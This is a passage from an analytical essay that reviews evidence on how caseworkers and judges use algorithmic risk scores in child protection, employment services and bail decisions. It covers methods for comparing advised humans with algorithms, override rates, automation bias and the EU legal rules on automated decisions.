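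For any benefit below one standard deviation, caseworkers with the tool did slightly better than this best case, but the difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The claim in the paper's abstract that the combination "would outperform algorithmic automation" is too strong for this estimate. A real rule would probably have done worse than the best case, which rests on a favourable assumption. But the calculation doesn't measure how much worse, and it covers only a rule that ranks children by this score.

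The second estimate concerns whether caseworkers who had the tool should have relied on it a little more, for example by investigating every child with a score of 20. Among the children with that score whom caseworkers did not investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, so compulsory investigation might have helped. With the tool, harm was only 0.1 standard deviations above average. Caseworkers with the tool had apparently already found most of the endangered children in this group, although the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

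### Disparities between groups of children

Without the tool, harm was higher among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls. The estimates suggest that access reduced these gaps by 50–80%, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to a software error.

Their most striking finding on race is that, among children with below-median scores, caseworkers without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child, while the rates were similar with the tool. But the sample had only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. A percentage based on 23 unrelated children can have a margin of error of 20 points either way, and the margin is larger if the group includes siblings,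 because they share a decision. Across all scores, the investigation rate for Black children fell by 13 points with the tool, but this estimate is imprecise.

The estimates also suggest a drawback to automation, since ranking by score alone would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than caseworkers carried out without the tool. This comparison is more reliable than the estimates of harm because it requires only the scores and the cutoff.

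### Why one trial found gains and the other didn't

Caseworkers in Colorado used their tool about twice as often as those in Switzerland, but this difference alone can't explain the results, because even the Swiss caseworkers who opened the predictions didn't follow them more. The Colorado caseworkers also didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. If Grimon and Mills had measured only agreement with the algorithm, they might also have concluded that caseworkers ignored it.

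The contrast between the Swiss and Colorado trials therefore depends on outcomes, and some of it may be chance. The Swiss trial was probably too small to detect a modest effect on employment, so it doesn't rule one out. The Colorado result is only just significant, and a second trial might not reproduce it.

If the difference is real, the kind of advice may explain it. SAPS recommended which programme to choose, a decision that was the caseworkers' own job, and Behncke and colleagues suspect that some saw this as a threat to their autonomy. A similar Canadian system never reached a field test, partly because staff feared for their jobs. The Colorado score summarised records that caseworkers would otherwise have had to search under time pressure, and left them to judge the allegation. It was also harder to ignore, because one member of the team, usually the supervisor, looked it up and read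 it to the others, whereas a Swiss caseworker had to log in alone to see the advice.

These explanations are hard to separate because the two trials differed in all these ways. An employment office could test the explanations by randomly assigning caseworkers to receive a recommended programme, a short summary of the jobseeker's record with a risk score, or only a reminder to read the record. If the reminder worked as well as the score, the office wouldn't need the model.

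## Comparing advised caseworkers with the algorithm acting alone

An agency can learn whether an algorithm's score helps caseworkers by giving it to some of them and not to others. To learn whether the caseworkers' judgement adds anything to the algorithm's, it would also have to compare their decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. But in most public services a person has to make the final decision, often because the law requires it, so researchers have to estimate the results the algorithm would have had alone from cases that people decided.

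### Selective labels

Finding out what the algorithm's decisions would have led to is harder than listing them. Suppose an algorithm would leave 900 of 1,000 jobseekers to look for work alone, and that caseworkers left 800 of those 900 to do so but sent the other 100 to a programme. Of the 800, 480 (60%) found work within six months. We can't tell from the records how many of the other 100 would have found work without the programme, because outcomes are recorded only for the decision that was actually made, a problem known as selective labels.

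An analyst who ignores the 100 and reports 60% would be right only if the caseworkers chose them without regard to their prospects. If the caseworkers chose people who seemed to be struggling, and only 30 of the 100 would have found work without the programme, the correct figure is 510 out of 900, or 56.7%. If 45 of the 100 did find work, using their actual outcomes would give 58.3%, but this figure includes any effect the programme had on them.

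Courts have the same problem. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never finds out whether the defendant would have turned up for it.

### Extrapolating to a caseworker who leaves everyone alone

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way round this problem for bail decisions, and Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, applied it to the Swedish employment service. The method relies on some caseworkers using programmes much more readily than others. Suppose an office distributes its jobseekers at random among three caseworkers, so that each sees the same mix of people:

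| Caseworker | Share of people left to search alone | Share of those people who find work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 90% | 58% |
| C | 95% | 57% |

The more people a caseworker leaves without a programme, the lower the share of them who find work, since the extra people tend to have worse prospects. Extending a straight line through the three points to 100% gives an estimate that 56% would find work if nobody got a programme, although none of the three caseworkers left everyone without one. We would expect the same share if a caseworker drew lots to decide whom to leave without a programme, because the people chosen would have, on average, the same prospects as everyone else.

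To find out how the algorithm would do if it left 90% of people alone, the analyst removes the 10% with the worst predicted chances and repeats the exercise with the rest. Say the three caseworkers leave 84%, 92% and 96% of this group alone, and 61.4%, 60.2% and 59.6% of those people find work. Extending the line through these points to 100% gives 59%, so 59% of the people the algorithm would leave alone would find work. Caseworker B also left 90% alone, and 58% of them found work, which is 1 percentage point lower than with the algorithm and 2 points higher than with a lottery.

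Comparing the algorithm with caseworker A at this cutoff would be unfair to the algorithm. Her 60% is higher than its 59%, but she left fewer people alone, which makes a high percentage easier to achieve. Rambjer therefore repeats the calculation at many cutoffs and compares each caseworker with the algorithm at the cutoff where both leave the same share of people alone.

A caseworker with few clients can also get a high or low rate by luck. Rambjer corrects for this by replacing each caseworker's rate with

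w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate, where w = σ² / (σ² + s²).

Here σ² is the true variance between caseworkers and s² is the variance due to chance in this caseworker's rate. If the two are equal, a rate of 62% in an office with an average of 56% becomes 59%.

### What the method assumes

The method has a big advantage over forecasts from old records because it needs no assumption about how well programmes work or what caseworkers know. But it requires jobseekers to be matched with caseworkers at random. In Sweden, jobseekers book a slot for a remote meeting without knowing whom they will meet. Rambjer found that characteristics such as age, education and country of birth did not jointly predict whether a person's caseworker was one who left many people alone (p = 0.27).

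The comparison also assumes that caseworkers affect the people they leave alone only through the decision to leave them alone. This assumption is more believable in Sweden than in most places, because private companies provide the job-search help and a separate unit checks whether people are looking for work. But caseworkers told Rambjer that they could vary how often they contacted people.

The weakest assumption is that the line stays straight beyond the last caseworker. Caseworker C sent 5% of people to a programme, and the line implies that 37% of them would have found work without one. If every caseworker would recognise these people as being in serious trouble, that share might be only 10%, and the estimated share finding work if nobody were sent to a programme would be 54.7% instead of 56%. The error is likely to be smaller when some caseworkers send almost nobody to a programme. In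 the full Swedish sample, the share of people caseworkers did not send ranged from 71% to 97%.

### The Swedish tool

The Swedish tool estimated whether a jobseeker would find work within six months without help. It used 26 inputs, including age, education, previous unemployment and the desired occupation. Many of the inputs described the jobseeker's postcode area, such as its median income and unemployment rate, so the tool was not very good at telling neighbours apart. It was also trained on faulty records, as the agency found when it checked case files by hand and 20–25% contained notes about a job or a full-time course that was missing from the data.

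The agency put the tool's accuracy at 68%, compared with 57% for random classification. It replaced the tool in April 2023 with a model it rated as 74.9% accurate, so Rambjer's results are about an algorithm that Sweden no longer uses.

The tool recommended that people who scored above a cutoff look for work on their own. For people below it, the tool recommended either job-search assistance from a private company or intensive support, such as training or a language course. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score. They were free to depart from the recommendation, except that they needed a committee's approval to move anyone into job-search assistance against it.

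Rambjer studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. The caseworkers overrode 13.5% of the recommendations, counting only the choice between searching alone and any programme. A breakdown for a slightly larger sample shows that they treated the recommendations very differently:

| Recommendation | People | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 118,818 | 9% |
| Job-search assistance | 7,068 | 40% |
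| Intensive support | 5,477 | 74% |

Caseworkers rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations for a programme. Even so, 62% of their overrides put someone into a programme, because the tool recommended searching alone so often.

Some of these overrides may not be real. The agency's data don't record caseworkers' decisions, so Rambjer had to infer them. If the tool recommended someone for intensive support and no programme began within three months, she counts that as an override. Someone who agreed to a course but found a job before it started would therefore count as a successful override. If this happened often, the caseworkers would look better than they were.

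The advice also seems to have had little influence in borderline cases. At the cutoff, the share of people the tool recommended for searching alone jumped from zero to 95%, but the share who actually searched alone did not jump. For these people, Rambjer is in effect comparing the algorithm with caseworkers who had no advice.

### Most caseworkers beat a lottery but not the algorithm

If the caseworkers had followed every recommendation, they would have left 91% of people alone, and 56.6% of those would have found full-time work within six months. They actually left 87.4% alone, and 56.5% found work. This looks like a draw, but the caseworkers left fewer people alone and should have had a higher rate. At equal rates, the differences are:

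| Comparison | Difference in the share who found work | Caseworkers who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers and the tool's recommendations | −1.3 points | 20.0% |
| Caseworkers and the original risk ranking | −2.2 points | 4.8% |
| Caseworkers and a lottery | +0.5 points | 70.9% |

Rambjer writes that the caseworkers did 0.5 points *worse* than a lottery, but this must be a slip, because her table shows them doing better. The tool's recommendations beat a lottery by 1.8 points, and the caseworkers did 1.3 points worse than the tool, so they did 0.5 points better than a lottery. Rambjer has since defended the thesis that contains the study, and the summary in Uppsala University's *Lovisa Rambjer defended her doctoral thesis on 1 June* (2026) repeats the main conclusion that overrides made targeting less accurate and lowered employment.

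The original ranking was better than the recommendations because the agency raised the cutoff for people who had been unemployed longer. This gave them more programme places and left fewer for recently unemployed people at high risk. The change made the recommendations about 1 point worse, almost as large a loss as the one from caseworkers' overrides. An agency that wants its programmes to reach the people least able to find work alone should therefore check its own rules as well as its caseworkers' decisions.

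### When ranking by risk also maximises benefit

So far the comparison has scored caseworkers on whether they reserve programmes for people without good prospects. By this standard, a caseworker who gives the bookkeeping course to Nadia instead of Karl has made a mistake, even though she would gain four times as much from it as he would.

Rambjer describes an agency that cares about both need and benefit. The value of giving someone a programme place is

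α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)γ,

where y₀ is the person's chance of finding work without the programme and γ is how much the programme raises it. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher α puts more emphasis on need. If finding work here means avoiding long-term unemployment, Karl has a y₀ of 20% and a γ of 5 points, while Nadia has a y₀ of 40% and a γ of 20 points. At α = 0.2, the place is worth 0.20 if it goes to Karl and 0.28 if it goes to Nadia. At α = 0.6, it is worth 0.50 for Karl and 0.44 for Nadia.

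She states in Proposition 1 that ranking people by risk maximises the agency's total payoff, for any number of places, if and only if people with a lower chance of finding work always gain more from the programme. The "if" part holds because ranking by risk then gives the same order as ranking by gain.

The "only if" part is too strict for an agency that has settled on a weight. Karl gains less than Nadia, which violates the condition, yet ranking by risk is still right for any α above 3/7 (about 0.43), including α = 0.6. The condition is necessary only if ranking by risk has to be the best policy whatever weight the agency chooses.

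Rambjer contrasts this with bail. Jail prevents misconduct before trial by locking defendants up, so it prevents the most misconduct among those most likely to commit it. A court that only wants to prevent misconduct can therefore rank defendants by risk, and a judge can improve on an accurate ranking only by predicting risk better. But a caseworker could improve on even a perfect prediction of risk by knowing who benefits.

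### Total employment

The caseworkers' overrides could therefore have raised employment even though they made targeting by risk worse. To test this, Rambjer compared people who happened to get a caseworker who often overrides the tool with people whose caseworker rarely does. She held constant the share of each caseworker's other clients for whom the tool recommended searching alone.

Having an average caseworker instead of one who never overrides the algorithm lowered a jobseeker's chance of full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. After twelve months, the estimated fall was 0.7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rambjer had twelve-month data for fewer than half of the jobseekers. Jobseekers' total earnings were about 3% lower after both six and twelve months.

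Some of the early fall could be temporary. The caseworkers sent more people to programmes than the tool recommended, and people on a course have less time to look for a job. But the fall was only slightly smaller when Rambjer left out people still on a programme, and she attributes most of it to which people the caseworkers sent rather than how many. These checks can't rule out a later benefit, since a training course may take more than a year to help someone find a job.

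The comparison would also be misleading if caseworkers who override often were worse at something else, such as picking the right programme. Rambjer reports a small, insignificant positive correlation between overriding and success with clients on programmes, but her graph shows a slightly negative one (p = 0.098). If the graph is right, she may be blaming overrides for a little of the harm caused by poor programme choices.

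She also tried to separate overrides by direction. She estimated that moving someone from searching alone into a programme lowered their chance of work within six months by 16 percentage points, and that moving someone out of a programme raised it by 12. Neither estimate is statistically significant, so her conclusion that caseworkers mainly sent people to programmes that harmed them is too strong, though the evidence doesn't suggest that caseworkers were good at finding people who would benefit.

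The caseworkers who beat the algorithm on targeting had 42.7% of their clients in full-time work within six months, compared with 37.5% for the other caseworkers. This comparison is partly circular, because Rambjer identified the better group by how many of the clients they did not send to programmes found work, and those were almost nine-tenths of their clients. The clients they did send to programmes did worse after twelve months than those sent by the other caseworkers (24.5% compared with 32.8%). The better group overrode the algorithm slightly less often but were not significantly more experienced, so an agency could not have identified them by seniority.

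### Bad predictions or different goals

If caseworkers had been trying to rank people by risk and were simply bad at it, an agency could train them or limit their overrides. If they had other goals, it would first have to decide whether it shared them. Rambjer looked for evidence in the reasons that caseworkers had to record when they overrode a recommendation for job-search assistance. For people they left to search alone, she compared the share who found work with 55.6%, the estimated share if nobody got a programme:

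| Recorded reason | People | Difference from 55.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Has some work or a job starting soon | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Already gets help from a transition organisation | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

The people whom caseworkers expected to find work did so more often than average. Rambjer infers that caseworkers can predict reasonably well, and that they must have done worse than the algorithm partly because they also had other goals. The bottom three reasons support her inference, because none of them is a prediction. The agency's guidelines rule out programmes for company board members and for people who get help from a transition organisation, a body run by employers and unions that helps laid-off workers. An algorithm acting alone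 would have sent these people to a programme unless somebody had written the exceptions into it.

But these exceptions are too few to explain much of the 1.3-point gap between the caseworkers and the tool. Together, the three groups lowered the share who found work among everyone left alone by less than 0.2 points. The recorded reasons also leave out the most common kind of override, because caseworkers did not have to explain why they gave intensive support to about 11,000 people whom the tool would have left alone.

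The evidence that caseworkers predict well is also uncertain. A person usually had to be unemployed for at least six months before the tool could recommend job-search assistance, so 55.6% may be the wrong comparison. In another table, which covers only 69 overrides with the reason "good chance of finding work", the shares who found work were 34.9% for caseworkers below the algorithm and 55.7% for those above it. Neither share suggests much skill at prediction, and Rambjer doesn't explain why they are so much lower than the 62.4% in the main analysis.

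She thinks caseworkers tried to choose people who would benefit from a programme and failed. That would fit both the poorer targeting and the lower employment, and we would expect it if caseworkers have no reliable way of learning which programmes work for whom. They may also have overestimated the benefits of programmes in general, or given places to people who asked for them. An agency could find out more by requiring caseworkers to give a reason for every override.

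### Immigrants and natives

The tool recommended a programme for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. Caseworkers brought the two groups much closer together, mainly by sending more natives:

| | Tool's recommendations | Caseworkers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants sent to a programme | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| Natives sent to a programme | 6.6% | 12.7% |

Rambjer calls the tool substantially biased against natives, because immigrants' lower employment prospects justify only part of the difference. By her measure, access is fair if the share of each group in programmes is inversely proportional to the group's average chance of finding work without help. If natives have a 60% chance and immigrants 45%, the immigrants' share should be a third higher.

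This is a questionable standard for a tool meant to find the people in most difficulty. Suppose 5% of natives and 15% of immigrants have less than a one-in-five chance of finding work. A tool that selected exactly these people would select immigrants at three times the rate of natives, and it would count as biased by Rambjer's measure. Averages are a poor guide to how many people in each group are in serious difficulty. The Swedish tool may still have overstated the difference between the groups, especially as it relied so heavily on postcodes, but showing this would require comparing immigrants and natives who had the same score.

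She also reports that overrides lowered employment among natives but not among immigrants, though the data don't show that the effects differed. For natives, going from no overrides to the average rate lowered the chance of full-time work within six months by about 1.6 percentage points. The estimate for immigrants is a fall of 0.9 points, with a margin of error that includes both no effect and a fall of 1.6 points.

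### Judges who override

Judges did even worse than the Swedish caseworkers. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of bail decisions in a US city, using data from October 2016 onwards. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random decisions.

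*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* also reports that the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A ban on overrides would prevent some good decisions along with many bad ones. Ideally, a court would let only the best judges override the algorithm, but it would have to identify them from past cases, and a judge with few overrides can look good by luck.

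Pressuring judges to follow recommendations does not necessarily improve their decisions either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, examined judges running for re-election in contested partisan races. Shortly before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they soon returned to their old habits, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Perhaps they followed the algorithm in the cases that would look worst in a campaign, which were not necessarily the cases where it was most useful.

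### What a court experiment can and can't identify

When cases are randomly assigned to judges, researchers can extrapolate, but only if they trust the line they extend beyond their data. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, sets out a method that doesn't need such a line. It compares a human alone, a human with advice and an algorithm alone, and can be used even when a court experiment includes only the first two. In that experiment, judges receive the advice in randomly chosen cases, and a judge makes every decision.

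An invented example shows why the experiment can settle the comparison between judges with and without advice. Take 1,000 defendants in each group:

| | Judges without advice | Judges with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 |
| Released and misbehaved | 140 | 140 |
| Released and behaved | 560 | 580 |

Judges can make two kinds of mistake: they can release someone who misbehaves or jail someone who would have behaved. The court can count only the first kind, and there are 140 in each group. The number of defendants who would behave if released is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average. Since judges with advice released 20 more of these defendants, they must have jailed 20 fewer. The advice therefore helped, provided it affected defendants only through the judges' decisions.

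This reasoning doesn't work for the algorithm alone, because no group of defendants got its decisions. Suppose it would release 750 of every thousand defendants. Judges with advice released 650 of these 750, and 110 of the 650 misbehaved. The other 100 were in jail, and anywhere from none to all of them might have misbehaved if released. The algorithm alone would therefore have released between 110 and 210 people who misbehaved.

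The group without advice can narrow this range. Suppose judges there jailed 150 of the 750 and released 600, of whom 115 misbehaved. The range is then 115 to 265. The two groups are alike on average, so the number has to fall within both ranges, which leaves 115 to 210.

At the lower end, the algorithm alone would release 25 fewer people who misbehave than advised judges do, and would jail 55 fewer people who would have behaved. At the upper end, it would release 70 more people who misbehave and jail 40 more who would have behaved. The data are therefore consistent with the algorithm being better than advised judges in both respects or worse in both. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive sharp bounds of this kind, meaning that nobody can narrow them without extra data or assumptions. The method also works without an experiment if researchers can assume unconfoundedness.

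The range is narrow when judges jail few of the people whom the algorithm would release, but caseworkers in Sweden overrode too many recommendations for the range to be narrow there. Rambjer calculated the algorithm's best and worst cases as a check on her extrapolation, and the range was so wide that it included both her estimate for the algorithm and the caseworkers' actual result. She claims that the range rules out that overrides improved targeting, but it doesn't, because the algorithm might have done worse than the caseworkers. Her finding that the caseworkers fell 1.3 points short therefore depends on her straight-line extrapolation.

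## Finding out whether the advice has become the decision

Comparing caseworkers with an algorithm makes sense only if the caseworkers actually make the decisions. An agency's rules may give them final authority while their workload and software leave them little chance to exercise it. For example, a recommendation about Nadia may take effect unless her caseworker objects. If he needs ten minutes with her file to form his own view but has only six, the recommendation is in practice the decision.

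If the advice has become the decision, an analyst would get a better forecast by treating the tool as automated assignment than by guessing how caseworkers will use their discretion. The agency may also have a legal problem, because European data-protection law restricts decisions that no person really makes.

### Why an override rate proves little

The obvious check is the override rate, the share of recommendations that caseworkers reject. If the rate is 5%, caseworkers may have accepted the other 95% without reading them, or considered each one and agreed.

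*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) offers a way to separate the two. In its model, a judge follows the algorithm's recommendation with probability J and otherwise makes the decision she would have made without it. If her own decisions would match the recommendations in a share q of cases, and she is no more likely to defer in some cases than in others, then

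agreement = J + (1 − J) × q.

Suppose a tool recommends "no course" for 90% of jobseekers. A caseworker who never looks at it, and turns down 90% of people for unrelated reasons, will still agree with it in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. If she actually agrees in 95%, J is 0.13/0.18, or about 72%, so she defers to the tool most of the time. But if her own judgement would have matched the tool's in 94% of cases, the same 5% override rate gives a J of 0.01/0.06, or about 17%.

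The office can estimate q only from decisions that caseworkers made without seeing the advice. These could come from a control group or from running the tool on cases decided before the launch. In the Swiss pilot, agreement was the same with and without access to the recommendations, which suggests that J was close to zero. But J may change after a pilot. In one version of the model, a judge becomes more responsive when a larger share of her cases comes with a recommendation, so a pilot covering half the cases could underestimate deference after a full launch.

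Even a good estimate of J leaves open whether caseworkers override the right recommendations. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 40 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 5% |
| Office B | 5 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 5% |

Caseworkers in Office A are good at spotting errors, while those in Office B override recommendations at random. If Office B's managers told staff to think more independently and the override rate rose to 20%, its caseworkers would correct 20 errors but reject 180 sound recommendations in every 1,000 cases. A high override rate can therefore result from random choices, and the Swedish caseworkers' overrides made targeting worse.

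### Poland's 0.58%

Polish employment offices used a profiling tool from 2014 to 2019 that was officially advisory. It divided the unemployed into three profiles based on 24 questions about things like their age, work experience and willingness to move. The software filled in eight of the answers from existing records, and a caseworker filled in the rest during an interview. About a third of the unemployed ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from nearly all the regular programmes.

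Caseworkers could change the profile but hardly ever did. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures showing that caseworkers changed 0.58% of the results. Later figures were higher but still below 4%. Almost half of caseworkers had changed a profile at least once, but with an average of 234 unemployed people per caseworker, 0.58% comes to only one or two changes each.

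Caseworkers changed only 0.58% of the system's results, but they probably did not agree with all the rest. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to *Poland*, a news report from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decisions. A job centre can dislike a system and still accept most of its results, but with dissatisfaction this widespread, the low rate of changes seems to reflect reluctance to overrule the system more than approval of its results.

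Overriding a result was also more trouble than accepting it, which required nothing. The caseworker had to type a justification, which took time and could attract the ministry's attention, and the software displayed a warning in green that it registered every change. A caseworker who thinks a profile is slightly wrong may reasonably leave it alone if correcting it means ten minutes of writing and perhaps an awkward question from a superior. An agency could measure this effect by dropping the written justification in some randomly chosen offices. If overrides rose from 0.5% to 5% there, caseworkers elsewhere must have been accepting many results they disagreed with.

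The Polish caseworkers also had little time to consider whether the result was right, since they had to conduct the whole interview in a few minutes. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the caseworker had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Short interviews don't prove that the caseworkers deferred to the result, since the Colorado child-protection teams usually had only minutes for each report and still seem to have made good use of their score.

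### Overrides that leave no trace

The 0.58% also leaves out what caseworkers did before the software calculated a result. Jobseekers did not see the list of permitted answers, so caseworkers had to translate what people told them into one of the options. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. Some caseworkers chose "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score.

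*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, reports that many caseworkers treated the computer as the final decision-maker, some used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and others adjusted it to what the jobseeker wanted. A caseworker who changes an answer until the tool gives the profile they want has overridden the tool, but the log will record that they agreed with it.

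An auditor therefore has to check the inputs too. If caseworkers are steering the result, an unusual number of people will have scores just on the favourable side of a boundary between profiles. The software's records might also show that a caseworker changed an answer after seeing the result. Neither sign is conclusive, because an honest correction looks the same, but a caseworker whose corrections nearly always move people into the second profile is probably steering the result.

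*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) attributes the reluctance to override to both policy and working conditions, and again finds caseworkers working around the algorithm without openly correcting it. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) adds professional and technological factors and criticises earlier research for concentrating on the limits of human thinking. The Polish evidence supports this view, since having four minutes per person and a warning on the screen can lead a caseworker to accept the computer's suggestion even without a psychological bias.

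### What staff did when the score was wrong

To find out whether caseworkers are more like Office A or Office B, an auditor needs recommendations known to be wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced many of them.

In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores reports of suspected child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. A fault in the database queries sometimes gave the model a zero in place of the value in a family's records, so staff saw a different score from the one the correct data would have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the hotline caseworkers' decisions.

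The tool labelled the riskiest reports "mandatory" investigations, although a caseworker could still close one with a supervisor's approval. The results for these reports were:

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Would have qualified for the label, before the tool | 58% |
| Qualified for the label on correct data, after the launch | 71% |
| Displayed the label, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
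| Displayed the label by mistake | 57% |

The rise from 58% to 71% suggests that the caseworkers took notice of the tool, especially as the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. But they closed a third of the reports that showed the label, and they closed more of them when the label was wrong.

Caseworkers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, the agency offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and only 15% in the second, so the extra investigations were probably justified. Caseworkers investigated reports that should have carried the "mandatory" label at about the same rate whatever the displayed score, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

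Scores that were too high made less difference. Caseworkers investigated overrated reports about as often as correctly rated ones, except at the top of the scale. They may have been less able to recognise false alarms, or thought it safer to investigate a family unnecessarily than to miss a child in danger.

The 57% in the table overstates how often the label misled caseworkers. A report that should have scored 17 but displayed an 18 is still worrying, and many caseworkers would have investigated it without any label. The effect of the mistake is the difference between 57% and the share they would have investigated if the same reports had displayed the correct score. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not observe that share.

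An agency could estimate how much the score influences decisions by giving caseworkers files from closed cases, with either the original score or a deliberately altered one, assigned at random. If caseworkers chose to investigate 50% of the files with the original score and 57% of those with an altered one, the alteration would have led to seven more investigations per hundred files. Using altered scores for real children would be unethical, so the test has to be artificial, and staff who know about it may read more carefully than usual. The agency can reduce this problem by comparing the time they spend on test files with the time they spend on real ones.

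The caseworkers in Allegheny also had advantages that others may lack. They heard the allegation, could look up the family's records themselves and, at the time of the study, had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people who start work after a tool is introduced may be less able to notice its mistakes. The data end in December 2017, so the study cannot show whether the county's staff kept this ability.

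### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead to errors of omission, such as ignoring a child in danger because the score is low, and errors of commission, such as investigating a safe family because the score is high.

Testing for automation bias requires comparing algorithmic advice with human advice, because people might follow bad advice from a person just as readily. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc did this in a series of experiments they first published in 2021. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, participants were no more likely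 to follow the algorithm than the expert, so it showed no automation bias, and the second experiment confirmed this.

The second experiment also tested for what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. But a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. That is plausible, but civil servants may be less prone to selective adherence than the earlier participants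 regardless of the scandal.

Selective adherence may not show up in the overall override rate. If caseworkers override 2% of unfavourable recommendations about immigrants and 8% of those about natives, and the two groups are equally large, the overall rate is an unremarkable 5%. An auditor should therefore compare people from different groups who have similar scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that race or neighbourhood poverty affected how willing caseworkers were to follow the "mandatory" label, but several American studies of bail have found that judges treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

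Newer work suggests that automation bias depends heavily on the person and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The survey attributes much of the bias to this lack of incentive, but thirteen studies that differ in many ways can only suggest an explanation.

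In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An agency that worries only about rubber-stamping could therefore overlook a more common problem. But neither group consisted of caseworkers with people waiting to be seen, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. An agency should therefore test its own staff under their usual workload.

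### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a national law that protects the person's interests. Guidance from European data-protection authorities in 2018 requires human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under this guidance, an agency can't avoid the rule just by having someone click "confirm", although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it.

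The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued in effect that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The legal status of the calculation can therefore depend on how people use the score. A court applying this test would want to know the approximate value of J, though it would not use that term.

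The Austrian litigation shows how hard this is to judge in advance. In December 2020, the Federal Administrative Court overturned the data protection authority's ban on the employment service's tool. Three years later, shortly after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back because the lower court had not properly established how far the tool would determine what advisers did. The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban again in September 2025, but the tool had not launched nationally, so there were no nationwide records of how often advisers departed from it. Poland's caseworkers could also change a result, and a court that looked only at their formal powers would have learned little about what they did.

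The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse their output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. This may cover some employment tools, although it is debatable whether a bookkeeping course counts as essential.

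These duties do not apply yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Even then, the Act will require that staff be able to override a system, and it is easier to show that they can than that they do so when the system is wrong. The Polish software, for example, had a working function for changing the profile.

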